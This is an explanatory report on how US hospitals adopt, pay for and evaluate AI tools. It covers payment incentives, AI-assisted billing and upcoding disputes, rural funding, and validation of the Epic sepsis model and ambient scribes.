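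The survey results fit this explanation. Belonging to a group made more difference for predictive AI than for generative AI, and predictive AI usually needs detailed, well-organised records. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, those in groups were 43 percentage points more likely to say they had developed a model themselves. Richwine and colleagues think most hospitals that say this have probably adapted a commercial product, but even that takes staff whom a hospital with 25 beds rarely has.

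The ability to exchange data was the strongest predictor of AI adoption in a study of more than 3,500 hospitals by Yeon-Mi Hwang and colleagues, according to Cytel's *What a New Study on AI Adoption in US Hospitals May Tell*. The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, a professional body, makes a similar point about X-rays and scans in *Who Should Make Sure AI Reaches Everyone?*. It says the question in poorer departments is often whether they have the equipment to run an algorithm at all.

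Checking an AI tool is the fixed cost that a hospital can most easily skip. A surgeon must be trained before using a surgical robot, but a sepsis tool produces scores even if no one has tested them on local patients. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes a growing gap between hospitals in the staff, money and data they have for this work. *AI use is growing in healthcare* (Taylor, 2026) reports on an Oklahoma researcher who wants investment in hospitals that cannot afford to evaluate AI and introduce it safely. A small hospital may therefore have the same tool as a large one but know much less about whether it works.

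### What subsidies for electronic records achieved

The United States has already tried to close a gap like this. A 2009 law offered hospitals extra Medicare and Medicaid payments for adopting electronic health records (EHRs), with later payment cuts for those that did not. According to a widely quoted figure, 9% of hospitals had at least a basic EHR before the payments began. Adoption then rose quickly, and nearly every hospital now has one. Richwine and colleagues point out that generative AI has spread faster than EHRs did between 2011 and 2014, when the subsidies were in effect.

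The subsidies were less successful at giving hospitals equal abilities. Richwine and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nate Apathy, Jay Holmgren and Julia Adler-Milstein, which found that critical access hospitals had EHRs a decade after the law but struggled to keep up with more advanced functions. The payments rewarded hospitals for installing software and using it in specified ways, but did not give small hospitals permanent teams of analysts.

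The EHR a hospital chose may also affect how soon it gets AI. In 2024, 48.8% of hospitals with Epic's EHR had generative AI in it, compared with 15.6% of Oracle's customers, 14.3% of Meditech's and 3.0% of CPSI/Evident's. These figures are unadjusted, and Epic's customers are often larger and richer, but Epic's advantage persists after adjustment. Changing EHR supplier is a huge project, so some hospitals that met the terms of the subsidy with a cheaper system may now be waiting for AI because of that choice.

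A subsidy for AI could have the same weakness if it paid for licences, a cost that small hospitals already manage fairly well. Paying for shared staff to connect and check tools for many small hospitals would address the costs they manage less well.

### Are hospitals copying their rivals?

The medical arms race began because patients could see the equipment and switched to hospitals that had it. Most hospital AI probably won't start a similar race, because it draws few patients away from other hospitals. A patient choosing where to have a hip replaced, for example, is unlikely to know which hospital has the better sepsis tool.

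AI scribes might also lead hospitals to compete for doctors. Kessler and McClellan suggested that doctors may prefer a hospital whose equipment saves them unpaid work, and a tool that shortens their evening paperwork is a good example. If a neighbouring hospital offers scribes, a hospital may have to offer them too or lose staff, even if patients never notice.

Some hospital leaders feel pressure to adopt AI. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* calls predictive AI "table stakes", meaning the minimum needed to compete, and warns that competitive pressure is rising, though this is a trade association's opinion, not a measurement. Dyrda (2026), in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold*, reports that senior doctors and nurses at major hospital groups think AI spending is outpacing strategic discipline. That would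 fit either an arms race or ordinary enthusiasm for a new technology.

The adoption surveys cannot show whether hospitals copy their rivals, because they record which hospitals have AI but not whether a rival had it first. Copying would produce the geographical clusters in *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals*, but so would a hospital group switching on the same tool at all its sites in a region, or rich areas having more hospitals able to afford AI. A better test would repeat what Li and colleagues did for robots and check whether a hospital became more likely to adopt AI after its nearest neighbour did, leaving out neighbours in the same group.

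Surgeons often pressed hospitals to buy surgical robots, and in England hospitals with more urologists bought one sooner. With AI, managers may be leading instead. In an American Medical Association survey reported by HIT Consultant, about 85% of doctors wanted to be consulted or directly involved in decisions about adopting AI. This does not show how many are left out now, but doctors who were already making the decisions would have less reason to ask.

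### A new tool in an unchanged clinic

A hospital can adopt AI and still work almost as before. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) uses AI scribes in the NHS as its main example. A doctor who uses one to finish notes sooner benefits immediately. But under the NHS plan, AI is supposed to help raise efficiency by 2% a year, which requires clinics to see more patients. Booking systems, reception staff and colleagues would all have to change, and one doctor cannot change them alone.

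Ercole turns this into a game in which each doctor can reject the tool, use it partially, or use it fully and reorganise their work around it. Full use has a higher payoff than partial use only if

*α · Φ > (c_G − c_P) + (b_P − b_G)*

Here *Φ* is the gain from reorganising the clinic, which appears only once enough doctors take part, and *α* is the share of it that each doctor keeps. Full use has a cost *c_G* and a direct personal benefit *b_G*, and partial use has a cost *c_P* and a direct personal benefit *b_P*.

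Suppose partial use of an AI tool saves a doctor three hours a week but takes up half an hour, for a net gain of 2.5 hours. Full use saves two hours directly but loses three to disruption. If the whole clinic reorganises, it gains another ten hours per doctor, of which each doctor keeps 40%, or four hours. Full use then gives each doctor a net gain of three hours. But a doctor who switches first loses an hour a week instead of gaining 2.5. A clinic where everyone uses the tool partially will therefore stay that way, although everyone would be better off if they all switched together.

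Distrust of managers makes this harder. If doctors expect managers to fill most of the freed time with extra patients, they may think they will keep only 30% of the gain. Full use is then worth two hours to them, and partial use is the better choice even if all their colleagues reorganise.

Ercole advises building trust first, and then concentrating support on whole teams instead of paying individual doctors to use the tool. In the model, a trial that gets enough of a clinic to reorganise makes the next attempt easier, even if the clinic later slips back, because some of the disruption has already passed. A trial with a few scattered doctors does not have this effect.

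The model is an argument, not evidence of how many clinics are stuck. It assumes that doctors are alike and imitate colleagues who seem to do well, and that disruption stays just as severe until enough of the clinic has changed. The second assumption favours the theory, since some doctors might find ways to see an extra patient without a new booking system. Even without that assumption, surveys count a hospital with a scribe in every unchanged clinic as an adopter, just as they count one that has reorganised.

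MRI scanners and robots had less of this problem because most of their effect happened in one room. A single trained surgeon could get nearly all of a robot's benefit. Some AI tools are similar, and one that helps a radiologist read a scan may need few changes elsewhere. The tools with the largest promised savings tend to need the most reorganisation, so installation counts are least informative for them.

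### AI without a hospital

Patients can also use AI that no hospital has bought. Someone with a phone can describe symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot without waiting for a manager to buy it, an insurer to cover it or a doctor to prescribe it. None of the four gates between patients and the da Vinci robot applies, and distance from a hospital hardly matters. Scanners and surgical robots did not spread this way because patients could not use them at home.

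In 2025, 32% of US hospitals offered patients a chatbot, and 83% of those hospitals got them only from sources other than their EHR developer. A hospital's chatbot may be able to book an appointment or find a test result, which a general-purpose chatbot usually cannot do. But patients whose hospital has no chatbot can still ask a general-purpose one what a diagnosis means, so surveys of hospitals understate how many patients can get help from AI.

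This kind of access is real but limited. The chatbot cannot examine anyone, take a blood sample or perform a scan. It might persuade a man with chest pain in a remote town to call an ambulance an hour sooner, which could save his life, but he would still need a hospital that can open the artery.

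## Who pays for AI in health care, and what does the payment reward?

Patients can use a general-purpose chatbot without a hospital or insurer paying for it. For most other AI in health care, the hospital pays first and then tries to recover the money. It can bill insurers for each use of a few tools but must absorb the cost of the rest. A tool that helps a hospital send larger bills is therefore easier to justify than one that only helps patients.

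### Where the money comes from

Hospitals buy most AI with their own money, usually through a licence. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, point out that an ambient scribe is not medical care, so a hospital that pays for a licence gets no new revenue in return. They put total US spending on health information technology at about $46 billion, which also has to cover hardware, security and technicians' salaries. That leaves little for AI, so suppliers try to get paid from the much larger sums that insurers spend on care.

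For most services in a doctor's office, Medicare pays a single rate that covers all the resources involved (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services [CMS], 2026). This rate includes many AI tools, so the doctor receives the same amount with or without them, just as hospitals did with surgical robots.

A few tools, such as software that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, have their own billing code, which identifies a service on the claim so that an insurer can pay for it separately. Jain and colleagues cite research by Kevin Wu and others in which private insurers paid about 2.8 times as much as Medicare for that eye test. According to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Sita Kottilil and Amol Navathe wrote in *Health Affairs* in January 2026 that getting a code does not depend on clinical effectiveness.

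Medicare also makes temporary add-on payments to hospitals for new technology. In 2020, it agreed to pay up to $1,040 per patient for Viz.ai's software, which alerts specialists to a suspected stroke on a CT scan. These payments last only while a product counts as new, usually the first few years after the FDA authorises it. After that, payment may shrink or disappear (Healthcare Brew, *Rural healthcare crosses fingers for AI investment, reimbursement*). The hospital then has to decide whether to spend its own money on the tool.

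Finally, governments give grants. The largest US source for rural hospitals is a $50 billion federal fund.

### What a fee for each use rewards

Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for an AI licence and insurers pay it $50 each time it uses the tool. With a licence cost *L*, a fee *f* and *n* uses, the hospital earns

*f · n − L*

so it breaks even at *n = L/f*, or 2,000 uses. The software costs almost nothing to run one more time, so nearly every use after the 2,000th is profit. MRI scanners give their owners a similar incentive, but a scanner can only handle so many patients a day. Software can check every patient in the hospital overnight.

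The next table adds invented results for the tool, which helps prevent complications. The hospital starts with the patients at highest risk, so each further group benefits less. Under a fixed budget, the hospital saves $1,200 on care for each complication it prevents. Under payment by results, it saves nothing on care, but the payer gives it $2,000 per complication prevented. The last three columns show the hospital's yearly gain or loss.

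| Patients tested | Complications prevented | $50 fee per use | Fixed budget | Payment by results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | −$50,000 | −$28,000 | +$20,000 |
| 2,000 | 90 | $0 | +$8,000 | +$80,000 |
| 6,000 | 110 | +$200,000 | +$32,000 | +$120,000 |

Testing the last 4,000 patients prevents only 20 complications. With the $50 fee, the hospital earns $200,000 from these tests, and insurers pay $10,000 for each complication prevented, compared with about $830 among the first 1,000 patients. If staff time costs $15 per result, testing these 4,000 patients costs the hospital $60,000. The hospital would still test them for the fee, but not under a fixed budget, where it would save only $24,000, or under payment by results, where it would earn $40,000.

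A fixed budget has the opposite weakness. If a tool prevents blindness that would develop ten years later, the hospital saves nothing this year and has no financial reason to buy it, even if patients would benefit greatly.

Payment by results requires the payer to estimate how many patients would have had a complication without the tool, because nobody can observe a complication that did not happen. A company could look successful by enrolling people who would have done well anyway.

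How the supplier charges also matters. If it charged $30 per use instead of selling a licence, the hospital would earn $20 on each patient, starting with the first, but the supplier would have its own reason to encourage more use. Jain and colleagues warn that hospitals might respond by limiting use arbitrarily to control costs.

### Medicare's rules in 2026

Medicare has no single way of paying for AI. In July 2026, CMS proposed a category for hospital outpatient care called "Software as a Medical Service", which covers programs that analyse a patient's data to produce a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation (Becker's Payer Issues, *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*). CMS would temporarily place these programs in payment groups for new technology (Reed Smith, *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*). The proposal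 applied the label to 36 billing codes and would move 21 of them into these groups at close to their 2026 rates (*The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule*, a 2026 post on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy). CMS promised a fuller plan the following year.

CMS finalised its 2027 outpatient rule on November 3 (Muoio 2026, *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*). Medicare formally recognised software as a medical service that month, but officials were still working out what particular AI services are worth, according to Bettelheim (2026, *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*).

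Inpatient add-on payments are becoming harder to get. Starting in 2020, devices with the FDA's "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review, could qualify without the usual evidence that they improved on existing treatment. Becker's Spine Review's *CMS repeals breakthrough device fast track for new tech payments* reports that CMS has ended this exemption, so every applicant for fiscal year 2028 onwards must show a substantial clinical improvement. An AI company could therefore have to meet this standard for inpatients while receiving an interim fee for outpatients.

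CMS also wants to pay for AI based on outcomes. Its roadmap for clinical AI, published in November, proposes this for AI used in screening, prevention, lifestyle coaching and chronic disease management. One route is ACCESS, a pilot programme that pays digital health companies for some kinds of chronic care. The roadmap sets a "better than today" standard for safety and effectiveness, and would allow AI more autonomy as evidence accumulates. Whether this approach limits the use of unhelpful AI depends largely on which outcomes CMS chooses. Lower blood pressure, for example, is a closer measure of better health than the number of completed coaching sessions, which can rise without patients getting healthier.

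Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced a bill on paying for AI devices, arguing that CMS "lacks standard or consistent methods" of paying for them. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, whose members make medical devices, supports the bill. HealthLeaders reports that hospitals with thin margins, particularly nonprofit and rural ones, are reluctant to adopt tools that Medicare does not pay for. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, has generally preferred to include new technology in larger payments, because a separate fee for each item encourages overuse.

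A general fee can keep a useful tool from patients if the hospital pays for it and someone else gets the savings. A separate fee solves that problem but also pays for useless tests. Kottilil and Navathe suggest that Congress may need to give CMS new authority to consider clinical effectiveness when it decides how to pay for AI.

Germany already makes payment depend on evidence for health apps that patients use themselves, some of which contain AI. Since 2020, doctors have been able to prescribe apps from a national list, and public insurers must pay for them. The maker has to show that its app improves patients' health or care. If it cannot yet, the regulator can list the app provisionally, usually for a year, while the maker runs a study. The maker sets the price in the first year, so insurers can pay a high price for an app that turns out not to help. Since 2026, at least a fifth of the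 price has had to depend on results.

### Which tools hospitals bill for

Few AI tools have earned much from their billing codes. A study by Wu and others, cited by Jain and colleagues, used insurance claims to see how often doctors billed for AI. The FDA had cleared more than 500 AI devices, but only two kinds of tool had over 10,000 paid claims in four years: one that assesses coronary artery disease and the eye test for diabetes. Claims were much more likely to come from richer, metropolitan areas with academic medical centres.

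A tool with 10,000 claims over four years averages 2,500 a year across all its users, while the single hospital in the example above needs 2,000 a year to break even. So for most tools, a fee that would be very profitable at high volume has brought in little. The claims data end in 2023, when use was growing fast, so current numbers are probably higher.

Uncertain payment also affects which tools hospitals buy. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank cited by Bettelheim, found that lack of payment had limited the use of some promising clinical tools and led hospital groups to favour AI for administration, where the financial return is more reliable.

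### The argument that AI will raise costs

Jain and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, argue that AI will probably raise the total cost of care under current rules, without necessarily improving health. They start with the FDA, which checks whether a tool works but not whether it is worth its price. They cite a study in which almost half of the authorised AI tools had no clinical validation. A supplier can therefore start selling a tool without knowing whether it helps patients, and it still has to recover the high cost of computing, data and sales staff.

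Hospital technology budgets are too small to cover those costs, so the supplier fits its prices to the existing payment system. If it gets a billing code, insurers pay a new fee on top of what they paid before, and doctors have a reason to test patients who don't need it. If it sells a licence, the hospital has a new expense, which it may try to recover by having doctors see more patients or by billing more for each one. Most tools assist a doctor or nurse instead of replacing part of their work, so the hospital pays for the tool as well as the staff.

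One paper recommends that hospitals estimate a tool's benefits before buying it and check them afterwards, using shared standards and software to limit the cost of testing. It also recommends using AI where it can replace an existing expense. For example, a hospital that already employs human scribes could spend that money on ambient AI.

In August 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute similarly concluded that clinical AI could be either a cheaper form of care or a new source of inflation, depending on how insurers pay (reported in Shryock, 2026, *How should health care pay for clinical AI?*).

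AI could also lower the cost of providing care without lowering its price. Medicare sets many fees partly by how much work a service takes a doctor. Suppose it pays $100 for a service that takes 20 minutes, and AI cuts the time to five minutes. The doctor keeps the gain until Medicare lowers the fee. Because Medicare could do that, the Stanford argument is a prediction about current rules, not about AI itself. The small number of claims also suggests that fees for AI tools had added little to national spending by 2023. The stronger evidence of higher spending comes from AI that hospitals use for billing.

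### AI that raises the bill

In 2025, 45% of US hospitals used AI to suggest billing codes. A hospital's income depends on these codes as well as on the care it gives. According to a summary of the *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule*, Medicare bases its payment for an inpatient stay on the patient's diagnosis and severity of illness. Adding a diagnosis to the record can move the patient into a group that Medicare pays more for, even if the treatment is the same.

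An ambient scribe can have a similar effect because it writes down more of what happens in a consultation. Suppose a doctor has 3,000 visits a year and a $3,000 scribe licence, and insurers pay $90 for a simple visit and $130 for a more complex one. If fuller notes justify the higher fee for just 75 visits, or 2.5%, the extra income covers the licence. At 10% of visits, the extra income is $12,000. The higher fee is correct if the doctor was previously too busy to record all the work done, but otherwise the insurer is paying more for the same care.

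Suppliers can also earn more when bills are larger. Jain and colleagues describe contracts in which the supplier of a coding tool receives a basic fee plus a share of the revenue the tool adds. Tying payment to revenue rewards upcoding, which means recording a more serious illness than the patient has. Scribe companies are moving into coding too. Abridge, one of the largest, launched a tool in September 2026 that reviews notes and codes before the hospital sends its bill (Cass, 2026, *Abridge expands into mid-revenue cycle*).

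Insurers say hospitals' use of AI in billing is already costing them billions. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, commissioned an analysis of its members' claims. *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* estimates that $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending may be linked to more aggressive coding with AI. The estimate covers three years, according to the Healthcare Financial Management Association's *Payer study* (2026). BenefitsPRO (2026) reported that inpatient costs for the insurers' members rose about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and that the analysts attributed about a fifth of the increase to AI-assisted coding. Emerson's *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (2026) reports that a follow-up study in September put the added cost at $942 million through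 2025. The two totals may not count the same claims, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the practice has declined.

The most detailed evidence concerns childbirth. Fortune (2026) reported that at some hospitals, the share of maternity admissions with a code for anaemia caused by heavy bleeding rose from 4% to 12.3% between 2022 and 2025. Blood transfusions, a common treatment for the condition, hardly increased. An audit of the hospital group with the steepest rise found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

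The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated and says they ignore other causes of more complex coding, such as an ageing population. But ageing can't explain why recorded anaemia among new mothers tripled in three years. A better objection is that AI now catches mild anaemia that doctors used to leave out of the record. That would fit the flat number of transfusions, since mild cases don't need one. It doesn't fit the audit's findings, but the audit covered only the most extreme hospital group.

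There is fairly good evidence that some hospitals code more than they should, but weaker evidence that AI is the cause. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, from the insurers' association, links the two because the rise in coding intensity coincided with suppliers' announcements and hospitals' survey answers about adopting AI. It also analyzes ambient scribes and automated coding together, so it cannot show how much each adds. A stronger test would apply the difference-in-differences design that Horn and colleagues used for surgical robots.

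### Insurers respond with AI

Insurers also use AI to audit claims and issue denials, as Gale (2026) describes in *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges*. The Blue Cross Blue Shield companies plan to search their data for signs of upcoding and set rules for hospitals that use AI. Hospitals and insurers resemble rival hospitals in a medical arms race. If a hospital spends $1 million on AI to win larger payments and an insurer spends $1 million on AI to refuse them, payments may end up unchanged, leaving each side $1 million worse off.

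So far, the technology has not solved hospitals' financial problems. *Hospitals write off $132B as AI fails to move the needle* (LaPointe, 2026) reported in November that US hospitals lost an estimated $132 billion in 2025 to unpaid bills and insurers' final denials of claims. That was nearly 18% more than the year before, even though hospitals had increased their budgets for billing technology. The estimate came from Kodiak Solutions, a company that analyses hospitals' billing.

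The losses might have been larger without AI. Kodiak's *Healthcare Provider Organizations Saw Net Revenue Losses From Final Denials* reports that cash flow improved in 2025 at the hospitals it tracks. Fierce Healthcare's *Despite better cash flow, providers missed out on more revenue in 2025* quotes a Kodiak executive who says insurers are paying simple claims faster but asking more often for proof that care was necessary. Some of the losses also come from unpaid patient bills, which have little to do with coding. Hospitals collected 42.4% of what insured patients owed them in 2025, down from 45.1% a year earlier.

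### Grants and cuts for rural hospitals

A US law signed in July 2025 both cut Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and created the $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program. The fund gives states money over five years, and they may spend some of it on training and technical help so that rural hospitals can adopt AI and other technology.

This money could cover the setup and testing that small hospitals struggle to afford. Healthcare Brew cites a software company's estimate that adding AI costs from $40,000 for a simple tool to more than $100,000 for a customised one. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology at a hospital in Valentine, Nebraska, told Zionts and Tahir (2026) that AI was already saving clinicians time. But their article, *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, notes that several reports found little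 evidence that AI improves access or health in rural areas, and that it is unclear how well states will track what their money achieves.

Hospitals that use grants to buy AI tools must keep paying licence fees after the grants end. Carrie Cochran-McClain of the National Rural Health Association told Healthcare Brew that the fund could cover start-up costs, but that hospitals would need a lasting source of payment afterwards. Without one, the AI tools could end up unused, like some MRI scanners in poorer countries.

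Medicare helps critical access hospitals pay for AI because it generally pays them 101% of the reasonable cost of treating its patients, instead of a fixed price. If a hospital pays $30,000 a year for an AI tool and Medicare patients account for half of its care, Medicare covers about $15,000. The hospital has to cover the rest from other sources, and about half of rural hospitals already lose money on their operations.

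The Medicaid cuts will make that harder. Kodiak Solutions' *Medicaid disenrollments from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* cites estimates that between 7.8 million and nearly 15 million people will lose coverage. Hospitals could lose 0.4% to 1.4% of their net revenue, or up to $25 billion in one year. Kodiak calculates that this could wipe out more than 70% of an average hospital's net income. The rural fund averages $10 billion a year but covers only rural areas, so comparing the two totals doesn't show whether rural hospitals will gain or lose overall.

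Nearly half of hospitals were losing money in November 2026, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Margins hit new low as hospitals brace for uninsured surge*. The Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *The Hospital Bad Debt and Charity Care Crisis* reports that smaller hospitals have had some of the steepest increases in unpaid care.

Hospital groups are already becoming stricter about buying AI. Bruce (2026), in *HR 1 is changing how health systems buy AI*, reported that leaders at five groups expect purchases to have to meet much stricter standards as the cuts approach in 2027. This could keep out tools with no proven benefit, which would be good for patients. But a hospital short of cash is likely to judge a tool by how soon it pays for itself. If it can afford only one $40,000 licence, a coding tool that lets it bill $60,000 more this year will look better than one that prevents strokes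 five years from now.

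## Are hospitals using AI before it has been shown to be safe and useful?

Many US hospitals have used AI on patients before anyone had shown that it improved their health, and some did so before anyone but the supplier had checked its accuracy. The best-documented case is a tool for predicting sepsis. But a few AI tools have improved patients' outcomes, so waiting for evidence can also lead to avoidable deaths.

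### The Epic sepsis model

The EHR company Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. It calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes from the hospital's records, and a high score could alert staff. The tool was attractive because sepsis kills many hospital patients and early treatment improves survival, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis score. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect.

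*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it flagged patients in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, because it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

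The two results differ partly because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and counted sepsis as starting when a doctor acted on it. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by picking up infections that doctors already suspected. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, said Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

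Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would work at another.

In November 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The table shows its results when each health system set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

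| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for a score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7–14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

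Even with a high AUC, most alerts are false because sepsis is uncommon. If a model catches a share *s* of cases, correctly leaves alone a share *c* of other patients, and a share *p* of all patients have sepsis, the share of flagged patients who have it is

*s · p / (s · p + (1 − c) · (1 − p))*

At MetroHealth, sensitivity (*s*) is 0.60, specificity (*c*) is 0.96 and the prevalence of sepsis (*p*) is 0.018, so about 20% of flagged patients have sepsis. If sepsis were as common there as in Oregon, where *p* is 0.064, about half of the flagged patients would have it.

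A hospital should not copy another's alert thresholds. At Michigan, a threshold of 37 instead of 14 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. All four health systems in the 2026 test had tuned the model first, so the results may not apply to hospitals that skip this step. The test also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

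### How many hospitals test their tools

A hospital can find such problems by testing a tool on its own patients' data, known as local evaluation. It can check for accuracy and bias, and keep monitoring the tool after introducing it.

Bias can do a lot of harm unnoticed. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of software that chose patients for extra care. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected, but would have made up 46.5% if the software had judged illness fairly.

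In 2023, 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias (McDill 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). In 2024, ASTP/ONC found that 71% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias. Testing varies widely between hospitals. The table shows the share of hospitals that did each check on most or all of their predictive AI in 2024.

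| Hospitals | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| In a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Epic's EHR | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Another EHR | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap in AI testing between independent hospitals and those in groups widened from 2023 to 2024. The share that tested AI for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in groups but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

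Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of them used it, and 59% of those had not tested most of it for accuracy, so about 22% of all independent hospitals used predictive AI that was mostly untested. The same calculation gives about 21% for hospitals in groups. Patients may therefore be about equally likely to encounter untested AI at either kind of hospital, but those at hospitals in groups are much more likely to encounter tested AI.

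These figures are probably too favourable. They leave out hospitals that did not know whether they had tested their models for accuracy (15%) or bias (21%). The survey also did not define how thorough a test had to be, so a hospital that looked at one month of alerts could give the same answer as one that ran a study like Michigan's. The American Hospital Association notes that hospitals' evaluations vary in depth.

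Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, probably because building and testing need the same skills. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were also more likely to test models that predict a patient's risk than those used for billing or outpatient follow-up. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, the researchers' possible explanations for skipping tests include cost, a lack of skills or financial incentive, and a belief that testing isn't required.

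### Are hospitals that test more also more cautious?

If careful hospitals wait for evidence, those that test their predictive AI most thoroughly should be slower to adopt generative AI. Everson and colleagues examined this using the 2024 survey, counting how many of the three checks each hospital did on most or all of its predictive AI.

| Checks done | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
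|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used generative AI with those that planned to within a year, adjusting for other differences. Hospitals that did all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to already be using it than those that did one (confidence interval 4.5 to 19.6). Hospitals that did no checks were also less likely to be using it, probably because they lacked the staff or software.

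Caution is a reasonable explanation for the delay among the most thorough hospitals, but the timetables of a few for-profit companies could also produce much of the pattern. For-profit hospitals reported the most testing, with 83% checking most or all of their models for accuracy, and 51% planned to adopt generative AI within a year. A for-profit company usually decides for all its hospitals at once, and the analysis adjusted for type of ownership but not for which company owned each hospital. The comparison group is also small, because fewer than one in ten hospitals with predictive AI did exactly one check.

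If hospitals were cautious about generative AI, they probably weren't for long, since 77% used it by 2025. The survey asked only about tests of predictive AI, so it doesn't show whether hospitals tested generative AI. A hospital can check a sepsis model's predictions against which patients developed sepsis, but to test an AI scribe, someone has to compare its notes with what was said during the visit.

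### What AI has done for doctors and patients

The best evidence on ambient scribes concerns doctors' time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing scribe called Nabla, or no scribe for two months. Doctors with Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% compared with doctors who had no scribe. Those with DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7%, a difference that chance could explain. For a doctor who spends five minutes on each of 20 notes a day, a 9.5% cut saves 9.5 minutes a day. Doctors with either scribe also reported slightly less burnout, but two months is too short to show whether that lasts.

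Studies of everyday use have also found modest time savings. Carepathiq's *AI scribes can save clinicians time* reports that in one study, only 32% of adopters used the scribe for more than half of their visits, and this group got most of the benefit. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* (2026) reports that in a separate comparison, people still wrote better notes than AI scribes. The researchers who made that comparison wanted independent tests of note quality before hospitals adopt scribes on a large scale. Medical Economics (2026) describes a review that screened more than 1,400 studies of scribes and found only six that met its standard for real-world evidence. Suppliers have updated their scribes since the 2024 trial, so current versions may save more time.

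A few predictive tools have helped patients. In a Taiwanese trial of nearly 16,000 hospital patients, published in 2024, some doctors received an alert when an AI analysis of a patient's heart tracing indicated a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died when doctors had access to the alerts, compared with 4.3% when they did not, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced a sepsis model called COMPOSER. That study compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements in care may explain part of the fall.

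AI that reads scans finds more disease, but its effect on survival is less clear. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* cites a large study in which AI-assisted breast screening found 17.6% more cancers without calling back more women for further tests. As with prostate cancer, some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The same review reports that AI alerts have sped up stroke treatment, but that nobody has firmly established a long-term survival benefit.

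Most studies of clinical AI do not measure patients' health. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* examined 20 studies of AI that reads images at or near the bedside. Three measured only technical accuracy, 13 measured things such as speed, and four recorded what doctors did in response. None measured patients' health, although one included more than 30,000 patients.

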